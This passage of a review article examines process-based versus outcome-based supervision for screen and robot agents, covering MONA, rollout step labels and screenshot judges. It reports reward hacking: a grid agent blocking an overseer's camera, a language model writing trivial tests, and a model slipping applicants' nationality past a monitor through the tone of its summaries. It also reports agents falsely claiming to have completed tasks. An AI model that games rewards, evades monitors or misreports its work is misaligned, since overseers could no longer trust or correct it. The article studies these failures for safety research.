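Here J(π) is the policy's true average total reward, J_r̂(π) is the average according to r̂, |𝓡| is the number of candidate functions and n is the number of recorded attempts. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The important term is C, which measures how well the recorded attempts cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given state and how often the recorded policy did. Suppose a task consists of ten choices between two movements, and earlier choices don't affect later states. If the recorded robot chose at random and the new one always follows one fixed sequence, each movement in that sequence is twice as common under the new policy, so C is 2, but the whole sequence is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common. Earlier analyses suggested that outcome supervision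 depended on the larger ratio, but Jia and colleagues showed that the smaller one is enough.

Researchers have concluded that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Those factors can still be large in practice. If attempts grew from 10 steps to 100 with everything else unchanged, a developer would need 1,000 times as many recordings to keep the same guarantee, although the true requirement might be lower. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a family of problems that illustrates the difficulty. At each of H steps, one of two actions earns a small amount Δ more than the other. The learner sees only one label, either 0 or H, whose average equals the total reward. Changing one action therefore changes the chance of the higher label by only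 Δ/H.

The theorem also depends on assumptions that may fail for a real agent. The true reward function must be among the candidates, and the recorded attempts must cover what the new policy will do. Different histories must also be able to lead to the same state. In a language model that writes one word at a time, the state contains everything written so far, so each state has only one history and the advantage of the smaller ratio largely disappears. This last assumption may hold better for a robot, since a mug can reach the same spot by many routes. An agent that keeps all its past screenshots in memory is more like the language model.

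For safety, the most important assumption is that R is the true total. If the overseer scores only the final scene, R leaves out the swing past someone's face, and so will r̂, however many recordings the learner has. The theorem covers how much data a learner needs when the overseer can score the whole attempt correctly, which an overseer of visual agents often cannot do.

A second result applies when developers can start new runs from any point in an attempt and see how they end. They can use these runs to estimate Q, the total reward to expect after taking a particular action, and the advantage, which is Q minus the average reward to expect from the same state. Jia and colleagues proved that using the advantage as the step reward leads to the same best policy as the true reward, while using Q can lead to a bad one. For example, while the robot holds the red mug just above the tray, success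 is likely, so Q is high at every moment. A robot rewarded with Q could earn more by hovering there than by finishing. The advantage of hovering would be zero or negative, because it doesn't improve the robot's prospects.

### The case for approval in foresight

The safety argument is about what training encourages, and it would matter even if outcome data were free. Stuhlmüller and Byun made it in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the research organisation Ought. They compare approval in foresight with the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before it had produced any results, because it consisted of well-understood parts and followed a well-understood plan. Their argument has roughly five premises:

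1. People cannot write down everything they want in the long run, so they measure results with substitutes that don't fully separate what is good from what seems good.
2. As AI systems become more capable, training them to score well on these substitutes will eventually favour harmful shortcuts, such as tampering with sensors, wherever those are easier than doing the task.
3. This pressure disappears if people choose each part of a system because they understand why it will do its job, and not because it produced high scores.
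4. People, or the systems themselves, can divide long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own.
5. Systems built this way can work well enough for developers to choose them.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action separately, a later change in their preferences would not increase the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not encourage the assistant to change them.

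The claim that such systems can compete is probably the weakest part of the argument. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge the difficulty, writing that a developer can almost always improve any one measure by training the whole system on it. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. But approval in foresight has a practical advantage for tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasts several decades ahead.

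One reader of the essay doubted that understandable parts add up to an understandable system. The reader thought a system trained for a known outcome in a known environment might be easier to predict than an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, limited human effort might be better spent on specifying the outcome. This seems persuasive for tasks where a program can check the whole result, such as filling in a form correctly. It seems less persuasive for a household robot, where even a long criterion had gaps, as described in the previous section. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest using outcome feedback for tasks that have a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest.

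Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first had a different objection. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, he describes an AI system that alternates between thinking and printing a step. An overseer can read the steps, but each one is the outcome of hidden thinking, so calling the method "process-based" seemed to him "almost a shell game".

Byrnes changed his mind about what the method was for after a long discussion with Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed a version that does not require anyone to understand the AI's thinking. As Byrnes reports it, the AI thinks without internet access or human contact, then proposes an action. Usually the action goes ahead, but occasionally an auditor stops the system and judges how sensible the proposed action looks, without carrying it out. That judgement is the only training signal, and it affects only the thinking since the previous action.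 The AI could think for five hours in ways that nobody can follow, and the method would still work as intended, because training never rewards the AI for the effects of its actions.

Byrnes agrees that this solves one problem. Under ordinary training, an AI might gain a little money or influence without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result, and receive a reward. Over many rounds, it could become more aggressive and better at hiding what it does. Karnofsky's version prevents this. It does train the AI to make proposals look better to auditors than they are, but both men consider that much less dangerous.

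Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about how much danger remains when the steps are supervised. Byrnes expects a capable AI to develop goals about the future anyway, because predicting what an auditor will approve requires thinking about consequences. Those goals might match the auditor's wishes throughout training and then diverge from them in a new situation, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Karnofsky accepts that this could happen but considers it noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results.

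Byrnes considers the drawback more serious. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. The question might be vital, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project couldn't tell it from a thousand similar but useless ones. An audit thorough enough to tell the difference might take nearly as long as the project. He therefore doubts that a highly capable AI trained this way could achieve anything significant. He adds that his view assumes future AI will learn mainly through reinforcement and planning, and might not apply to systems based on language models.

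### MONA and the blocked camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval in foresight into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

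E denotes an average over what may happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA removes all the later rewards and adds an approval score:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The immediate reward r_I can come from the environment. The approval r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. An action that prepares for something useful can therefore still earn a reward, but only if the overseer can tell in advance that the action will help.

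In one test, an agent can interfere with the overseer's view. The agent moves around a grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box, which lets it put both boxes in the hole and earn almost 2 points instead of almost 1.

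The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training, but with MONA it pushed in one box, as intended. Under MONA, moving a box in front of the camera earned no immediate reward and no extra approval from the overseer, and the point for a second box came too late to influence that decision.

The grid test favoured MONA in one respect, because the researchers calculated the approval scores from a policy that already behaved as they wanted. The overseer therefore began with a complete and correct idea of how to do the task. When the researchers added random errors to the scores, the agent trained with MONA did worse. Letting the agent take several future steps into account improved its performance, but too many steps brought back the camera trick. Even with large errors, the researchers could find an intermediate range of steps where the agent did the task well without cheating. In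 practice, a developer would have to find that range without being able to recognise every form of cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs, as judged by tests the model never saw.

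In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass the information on through the summary's tone. A Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent got a favourable summary, while the summary for an otherwise identical English teacher drew attention to how little money she had left. A monitor looking for references to nationality found almost nothing. Under MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

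These results depended on approval that ignored what happened next. When the researchers instead had an unchanging copy of the model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval, the main model again learned to hide nationality in its tone. This is a problem for automated process supervision, because estimating a step's value from later results is one of the easiest ways to label it. Such labels can show where an attempt went wrong, but they can also reward the first step of a trick that nobody has noticed.

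Training with MONA sacrifices some performance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected answers instead of computing them. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented the method as preparation for agents whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

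### What is a step for a visual agent?

In written mathematics, a step is usually a line of the solution. For a visual agent, a step could be at least three things: a written thought, an action such as a click or a movement, or a change in the scene.

Written thoughts are the easiest steps for a person to read and the closest to those in the mathematics experiments. Before a robot moves, its model might write "the red mug is behind the bowl, so I will approach from the left". A judge could reward the thought for being true and sensible. However, Uesato and colleagues caution that such text may not describe the computation that determines the action. The robot could still hit the bowl after writing a careful plan, and it could also place the mug perfectly after writing nonsense.

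OpenAI has moved away from rewarding this kind of step. In 2023, it argued that process supervision was good for safety because it directly trained a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company says it hides written reasoning from automated graders during training. It does this because written reasoning is useful evidence of what an agent intends only while the agent has no incentive to make it look good. If a grader penalised every thought about blocking the camera, the agent might stop having those thoughts or just stop writing them down. The overseer could not easily tell which had happened, and would have lost one of the few ways to find out.

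The loan experiment only partly supports this concern. It showed that a model can learn to get information past a monitor that reads all its output. But when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, the model still hid nationality in its tone. The incentive to use the information therefore came from the reward for good loan decisions, and the penalty seems to have made little difference.

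Actions are harder to fake, because the agent has to perform them to get anything done. They are also harder to judge one at a time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut for agents than in mathematics, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. An agent looking for a setting may open the wrong menu, close it and try another, which is a reasonable way to search. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it was false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. By that rule, opening the wrong menu might count as a major mistake, although undoing it takes one click. Sending an email to the wrong person is much worse, but the click that sends it may look just as ordinary.

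The size of an action matters too. In MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a new observation that it can respond to. On a computer, a step is typically one click or one piece of typing. For the two-armed robot described earlier, it would be a chunk of 25 planned movements. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in a single step. A chunk of 25 movements could easily be long enough to break the mug. Shorter chunks would give the overseer more control but also more steps to check.

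A change in the scene is often closest to what the overseer cares about. For example, the gripper closes on the mug, the mug leaves the table, and then the mug touches the tray. These changes are fewer than the movements that produce them, and the overseer can judge them without knowing how a robot's joints work. Progress scores measure such changes. But each change is also a small outcome, so a misleading camera view can fool a judge of the change just as it can fool a judge of the final image.

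Under MONA, such a change could still count as an immediate reward, but the judge would have to decide whether to approve the proposed movement before the robot made it. Unlike scoring a recording, this would require the kind of spatial prediction at which models did much worse than people on *SpaceCast-Bench*.

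## How can step labels be produced without people?

Lightman and colleagues needed people to label about 800,000 steps of written mathematics. Few developers could afford to repeat this for agents that may take hundreds of steps on one task. A common alternative, also from mathematics, labels steps using the final answer. A language model finishes a partial solution several times, and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer.

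### Scoring a step by what follows it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they gave a language model the problem and the solution up to the step in question, and had it write the rest eight times. Each of these runs to the end is a rollout. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write the score of step t as

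cₜ = (correct rollouts from step t) / (all rollouts from step t)

Suppose the problem is to find what a customer pays for 12 mugs at £4 each with a 25% discount. The first step of a solution correctly gives the full price as £48, and six of eight rollouts from there reach the right answer, £36. The second step wrongly gives the discount as £25, and only one of eight rollouts from there reaches £36, because in that one the model corrects the mistake. The score drops from 0.75 to 0.125, so the second step is probably where the solution went wrong.

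Developers can use the score itself as the label, called a soft label, or use a hard label, which is 1 if any rollout succeeded and 0 if none did. The wrong discount would therefore get a hard label of 1. Luo and colleagues used soft labels for their main results. In a small test, a reward model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

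A developer who only wants to find the first mistake doesn't need to run rollouts from every step. Luo and colleagues use binary search instead. They divide a solution into about 16 pieces and run eight rollouts from the middle. If at least one succeeds, they assume the first half is sound and search the second half. If none succeeds, they search the first half. Four rounds locate the piece with the mistake, using 32 rollouts instead of 128. In general, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM, where M is the number of steps and k is the number of rollouts per point checked. The search follows the same rule as a hard label, so it would pass over the wrong discount and identify a later step as the first mistake.

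They also store the rollouts and search them for further mistakes, prioritizing failed rollouts that started from a point where success was likely. With the same compute, this produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from running rollouts at every step.

Luo and colleagues report that Gemini Pro's success rate on 500 competition problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, but most of that gain came from majority voting rather than step labels. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote among them reached 67.2% without any step labels. Weighting the votes by step scores added the other 2.2 percentage points. Human step labels from Lightman and colleagues added only 0.4 points in the same test.

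Wang and colleagues also used their step scores as rewards in training. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. When trained with an outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

### What the labels miss

A rollout score estimates how likely the solution is to succeed, which is not quite the same as whether the latest step is correct. In the terms of the previous section, it estimates Q, the expected total reward after an action. The change from one score to the next, such as the drop of 0.625 in the mug problem, estimates the advantage.

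The score also depends on the model that writes the rollouts. A weak model may fail after a good step, and a strong one may recover from a bad one. To check their labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps by hand. With four rollouts per step and a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were correct for 86% of the steps, but more rollouts made them less accurate.

More rollouts make the soft label more precise, but they also make a bad step more likely to get a hard label of 1, because that takes only one successful rollout. Suppose that 5% of the rollouts from a bad step reach the right answer, by luck or by correcting the mistake. At least one rollout will then succeed in about 19% of cases with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. With too few rollouts, a sound step can get a hard label of 0. If the model succeeds from a sound step 20% of the time, this happens in about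 17% of cases with eight rollouts.

Errors in the outcome check have a similar effect. In *VLAW*, the judge that answered a plain yes-or-no question accepted 8 of 18 failed robot attempts. If a developer used that judge to check eight rollouts from a hopeless position, and its errors were independent, at least one rollout would pass about 99% of the time, so nearly every bad step would get a hard label of 1. Soft labels would be less misleading, but they would still score hopeless positions at about 0.44.

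The most thorough criticism comes from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on rollout labels, on labels from a language model that read each step, and on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions, and is high only if both are high.

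| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Average F1 | F1 on the easiest problems | F1 on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems and worst on olympiad-level ones. On the hardest set, the reward model trained on rollout labels found the first mistake in only 12.1% of faulty solutions and rejected almost half of the correct ones. This weakness matters for oversight because step labels are most useful on tasks that are hard to check in other ways.

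The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of eight solutions and checked only the final answer. The model trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9% and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. Neither beat a majority vote. A developer who looked only at final answers would have preferred the reward model that was worst at finding mistakes.

The most worrying solutions for safety are those that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, as when the robot swings dangerously on the way to the tray. On such solutions, a reward model trained on the published *Math-Shepherd* labels found the wrong step 3.8% of the time on average. When the same starting model was trained on human labels instead, it found the wrong step 38.2% of the time.

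Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and a language model agreed on where the first mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this smaller set performed about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the language model's labels. After this filtering, hard labels also became clearly better than soft ones, contrary to what Luo and colleagues had found on their own data. Their largest final reward model scored 78.3, but o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 when they asked it to check the steps. It is therefore reasonable to ask a capable model for step labels directly, at least where it can read everything it needs.

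Other researchers reported similar difficulties. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) observed that training on automatic labels had so far brought limited gains. *SCAN* (2025) identifies the method's two main problems as noise and the amount of computation required.

### Why rollouts cost more on screens and robots

A program can continue a written solution from step 12 just by copying the first 12 steps into a prompt, but an agent on a computer has to continue from the same windows, files and account settings. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, and a developer runs eight rollouts from each step, with an average of 15 further actions each. At three seconds per action, labelling one attempt would take 30 × 8 × 15 = 3,600 actions, or three hours. Binary search would test about five steps instead of 30, which would take about 600 actions, or half an hour.

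The number of tool calls needed rises steeply with the length of the task, because a longer attempt has more starting points for rollouts and each rollout is longer. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per attempt on *OSWorld 2.0*. Running rollouts from every step of an attempt that long would take about 404,000 further calls, or two weeks at three seconds each. Binary search would take about 11,000 calls, or nine and a half hours. A developer can shorten the wait by running many virtual computers at once, but the total computing stays the same.

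Some states cannot be restored. Restoring a virtual computer from a snapshot does not unsend an email or return a live website to its earlier state. With a real robot, someone would have to put the mug, the bowl and the robot's arms back in place before every rollout, which may be impossible if the mug breaks. Eight rollouts from each of 30 steps would require 240 resets.

Binary search also fits these settings poorly, because it assumes that a mistake ruins everything after it. If an agent opens the wrong menu and closes it again, its chance of success hardly changes. The search would find the step after which the agent can no longer succeed, such as sending an invoice to the wrong person. That is useful to know, but the search would miss harmful steps that leave the chance of success unchanged.

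Researchers working on screen agents have therefore looked for ways to score the steps of a single attempt without replaying it. For robots, a common substitute is a model that rates progress directly from video.

### Judging an action from the current screen

One solution is to pay people to label a limited number of steps and train a model to label the rest. For *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected 52,000 actions on phone screens. Half came from agents attempting whole tasks in AndroidWorld, a test with 116 tasks on emulated Android phones, and half were single steps from a larger collection with more varied apps. People marked each action as right or wrong, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label. Chen and colleagues had considered using GPT-4o for the labels too, but found it significantly less accurate than human experts.

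The resulting judge receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the action, and returns "positive" or "negative". Chen and colleagues trained an agent on its scores, which raised the agent's success rate on AndroidWorld from 32.8% to 40.5%. An agent trained on outcomes reached 37.0%, so using step labels instead added about four completed tasks out of 116. Using the judge only to choose among the untrained agent's candidate actions gave a success rate of 37.9%.

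This method is closer to approval in foresight than rollout labels are, because the judge scores an action without seeing how the attempt ends. It differs from MONA in that the training formula also credits an action for the scores of later actions. An agent could therefore learn to make a move that the judge scores low if it leads to several that the judge scores high. The agent and the judge also started from the same model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and may share that model's weaknesses.

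A judge that sees a screenshot only once can easily be misled by how the screen looks. For example, it may reward an agent for filling in a form although the agent never pressed "Save". *GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent such errors by making the judge decide what to check and then look for evidence. First, a language model compares successful and failed attempts from a separate set of tasks and writes general principles, such as that an agent should submit a form only after completing every required field.

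During a new task, the agent proposes several actions at each step. The judge retrieves the relevant principles and turns them into criteria for the current screen, such as "the name and phone number are filled in". It can then use software tools to map the screen's layout, locate an item or enlarge part of the image, repeating this until it has enough evidence. The agent then carries out the action with the highest score.

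With Qwen3-VL-8B as both agent and judge, the success rate on AndroidWorld was 47.6% without a judge, 49.6% with an ordinary step judge and 54.7% with the new judge. Poor step supervision can be worse than none. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did slightly worse with the ordinary judge than without one, but improved from 20.3% to 24.6% with the new judge. On a second set of phone tasks, the ordinary judge reduced the older model's success rate from 51.1% to 45.7%.

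Nearly all of the new judge's gain over the ordinary judge came on easy tasks. Xiong and colleagues point out that a judge can't choose the right action if the agent never proposes it. On recorded steps, the new judge's accuracy was 64.3%, only about one percentage point higher than the ordinary judge's. Small advantages may add up over a long task, but the difference between the two judges on AndroidWorld was only about six tasks.

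### Working back from a finished attempt

The purpose of some steps becomes clear only later. Suppose someone asks a phone agent to email the March invoice to their accountant. The agent opens an old message, which looks like a distraction until the agent copies the accountant's address from it 15 steps later. A judge that sees the finished attempt can recognise the connection. However, its scores come too late to guide the agent during the task, and they may reward a harmful step because it turned out to be useful.

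*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard from the agent's own successes. When an attempt succeeds, a language model turns it into a list of milestones. For the invoice, these might be "invoice opened", "share button tapped", "address entered" and "message sent". If the agent later finds a better route, the language model updates the list.

In later attempts, a program computes the cosine similarity between a text description of each action and the next milestone on the list. CLIP-based rewards do the same with an image and a sentence. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the action receives that value as its reward and the program moves on to the next milestone. Because the program compares descriptions of actions, not their results, tapping a share button that did not respond might still be rewarded.

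In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone receive this reward, which discourages detours. In a failed attempt, every step receives a reward equal to the share of milestones the agent reached, and the milestone steps receive a bonus. If the agent reached three of the four milestones and then closed the app, every step, including closing the app, would receive at least 0.75. The agent can therefore learn that this attempt was better than one that stopped at the first milestone, but the rewards don't clearly identify the mistake. The weight of the milestone rewards shrinks during training, so the outcome matters more over time.

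On AndroidWorld, training with milestones raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent from 32.8% to 44.0%. Training on outcomes raised it to 39.7%, and training on a model's scores for each step raised it to 36.2%. Of the 21 hard tasks, the agent completed three (14.3%) before training, four (19.0%) after training with milestones, and two (9.5%) after training on outcomes. Differences this small are weak evidence that milestones help most on long tasks.

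Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 20.3% on AndroidWorld in Xiong and colleagues' tests, 22.0% in Chen and colleagues' table, and 32.8% in Zheng and colleagues' table. These differences are as large as the gains from most of the methods, so only comparisons within a single paper are informative.

A list of milestones can penalize an agent for taking another valid route. The agent might send the invoice from the email app instead of tapping the share button, and miss the second milestone. *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed list by tracking the items the task involves, such as the invoice and the accountant's address. The idea comes from methods for tracing traffic through a computer network.

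A vision-language model first lists these items and then looks for them in every screenshot. Each item i has a "stain", a number from 0 to 1 that changes from step to step:

sₜ,ᵢ = cₜ,ᵢ if the item is visible, and γᵢ · sₜ₋₁,ᵢ if it is not

cₜ,ᵢ is the model's confidence that it has recognised the item, and γᵢ sets how quickly the stain fades. If the model recognises the accountant's address with confidence 0.9 and γᵢ is 0.8, the stain is 0.9 while the address is on the screen, 0.72 one step later, and 0.58 the step after that.

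The software marks a step as a candidate key step if it has a strong stain or a stain that changes suddenly. For each candidate, it collects the surrounding screenshots and any others in which the same items had strong or changing stains. When the agent types the address, the judge can therefore also see the message from 15 steps earlier and check that the address matches. Linking screenshots this way might have exposed the error in the phone recording from *VeriCUA* in which a map had shown a closer park 18 steps before the end.

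The judge accepts a candidate if it establishes something new about the task. The reward for a step combines both kinds of evidence:

rₜ = λ · pₜ + (1 − λ) · kₜ

Here pₜ is the weighted average of all the stains, kₜ is 1 for an accepted key step and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is 0.5 and the average stain is 0.6, a key step earns 0.8 and any other step earns 0.3. The stain part measures whether relevant items are on the screen or were recently, so an agent can earn some reward just by looking at the invoice.

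Hao and colleagues report that the method improved success after training on AndroidWorld by a relative 3.2%, which would be 1.6 percentage points for an agent that succeeds half the time. Accuracy in judging whether whole attempts had succeeded improved by a relative 1.8%.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the agent's intentions instead of objects. A model reads what the agent wrote at each step and groups consecutive steps that share a subgoal, such as finding the invoice, attaching it or sending the message. An agent that took a different route would get different groups.

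A judge then gives every action two labels, one for how well the agent carried it out, from "completed" to "failed", and one for how much it contributed to the subgoal, with options that include "useful but inefficient", "exploratory", "redundant" and "harmful". A fixed table converts each pair of labels into a score from 0 to 1. The judge scores each group in the same way, based on whether it achieved its subgoal and helped with the whole task, and revises these scores after considering all the groups together. The final reward is the action's score multiplied by its group's score. If the agent carefully renames the invoice although nobody asked it to, the action might score 1 and its group 0.2, for a reward of 0.2.

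Shang and colleagues tested the scores on CUARewardBench, a set of recorded desktop tasks in which annotators marked important actions as good or bad. Their method classified 81.3% of the actions correctly. GPT-5 reached 77.7% with one standard prompt and 74.9% with another. The comparison did not include newer general models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The new method still accepted about 26% of the bad actions. GPT-5 accepted 38% with the first prompt and only 14% with the second, but the second prompt also made it reject more than a third of the good actions. A developer who worries mainly about rewarding bad behaviour might therefore prefer GPT-5 with the second prompt, even though it had the lowest overall accuracy of the three settings.

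Dividing an attempt by the agent's own words can also go wrong because, as the previous section discussed, those words may not describe what determines its actions. If an agent wrote "checking the address" while doing something else, the judge would start with the wrong subgoal. The judge could still notice the mismatch, since it sees the screenshots when it scores the actions.

### Where people remain

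Luo and colleagues describe their process as operating without any human intervention, but they also acknowledge that it needs problems with known answers. The methods for screen agents depend on people in similar ways:

| Method | What a model or program does | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Wang and colleagues, Luo and colleagues) | Completes solutions and compares the answers | Problems with correct answers |
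| Human-trained judge (Chen and colleagues) | Labels new actions and writes explanations | 52,000 right-or-wrong labels |
| Judge with tools (Xiong and colleagues) | Writes principles and criteria, and gathers evidence | Test tasks on which attempts can be sorted into successes and failures |
| Milestones (Zheng and colleagues) | Writes the milestones and matches actions to them | A success check for each training task |
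| Stains (Hao and colleagues) | Chooses the items, follows them and finds key steps | A success check for training, and the thresholds and weights |
| Subgoal groups (Shang and colleagues) | Groups and labels the actions | A success check for training, and the table that turns labels into scores |

Most of these methods still require human work for each task, though not for each step. In AndroidWorld, for example, someone has written a program for each task that checks whether the agent succeeded, and every attempt at that task can use it. A household robot given a new instruction has no such program, so a model would have to judge the outcome, and the model's errors would carry over into the step labels.

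Even small design decisions can set a standard of behaviour. In Shang and colleagues' method, the scoring table determines how much higher an exploratory action scores than a redundant one. An overseer who cares about privacy might want opening old messages to score very low, even if one of them contains the accountant's address.

The labels that Chen and colleagues collected depend least on outcomes, because an annotator can reject an action that would have worked. If each label took 30 seconds, 52,000 of them would take one person about 430 hours, or eleven working weeks. A company could afford that, but the labels may become less useful as agents change. Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels worked better on competition problems than the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. They suggested that this was partly because people had labelled solutions by GPT-4, which differed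 from those of the open models being tested. People would also have to label some new steps to check whether an automatic judge was still accurate.

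## How reliably can a model judge a computer-use agent from screenshots?

Most tasks on the open web, such as finding and buying a well-reviewed face wash, have no program that checks the result. Developers therefore have a vision-language model judge the result from the agent's screenshots.

Rosset and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to build such a judge. They call theirs the Universal Verifier, and they compared it with two older judges on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of human-labeled recordings that they also released.

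### Two earlier judges

WebVoyager, a 2024 test of web agents, came with its own judge, a model that takes the screenshots and the agent's final answer and returns success or failure. In the original validation on 300 tasks, the judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Developers later reported success rates of around 90% on the test.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted those rates. They ran six agents on a new set of 300 tasks, Online-Mind2Web, and had people review every attempt. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, and four of the others completed only about 30%. The earlier rates were higher partly because the old tasks were easy. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of them. The judge was also too lenient. Agents often claimed in their final answers to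 have done things they had not, and the judge accepted many of these claims. It also did worse on long attempts, which gave it too many screenshots to process at once.

Xue and colleagues replaced it with WebJudge, which works in three stages. A model first lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and discards any that score below a threshold. Finally, it decides whether the attempt succeeded, using the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of the agent's actions.

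WebJudge agreed with human judgments on 85.7% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge, both using o4-mini. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, so false claims in that answer can't mislead it. But when the user has asked a question, it can miss cases where the agent opens the right page and reports the wrong fact.

### From a task to a verdict

The Universal Verifier receives the screenshots, the actions and the final answer. Suppose the task is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The judge then works through these steps:

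1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the recording. Here the criteria are to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent may go without further permission.
2. A model gives provisional points for each criterion, based only on the agent's actions and text.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. The resulting table is the relevance matrix. In this example, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the other two criteria, while the last screenshot scored 10 for the purchase.
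4. For each criterion, the software selects the few most relevant screenshots, and a model writes down what evidence they contain.
5. A model uses this evidence to decide which criteria apply and to correct any false assumptions in the rubric.
6. A model scores the whole rubric again. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence.
7. A model looks for side effects that the user did not ask for and that the rubric did not anticipate.
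8. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The judge then lists the failures and where they occurred.

Comparing the agent's account with the screenshots can expose small fabrications. In one recording, an agent reported that an image-captioning system had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the page it had opened gave the figure as 2.8%. The search for side effects found that an agent asked to compare shipping options for a car part had also added the part to the shopping cart.

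This procedure requires many model calls. A typical recording with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65, although most of these calls could run at the same time.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the judge's improvement in kappa during development. Early rubrics often included requirements the user had never stated. For example, one task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

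An agent could also lose points several times for one mistake. For example, one agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The improved judge deducts points for choosing the wrong person but not for the search that followed. The attempt still fails overall because the user receives a wrong answer.

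The researchers also found that when a model wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, it tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. The first step therefore hides the recording.

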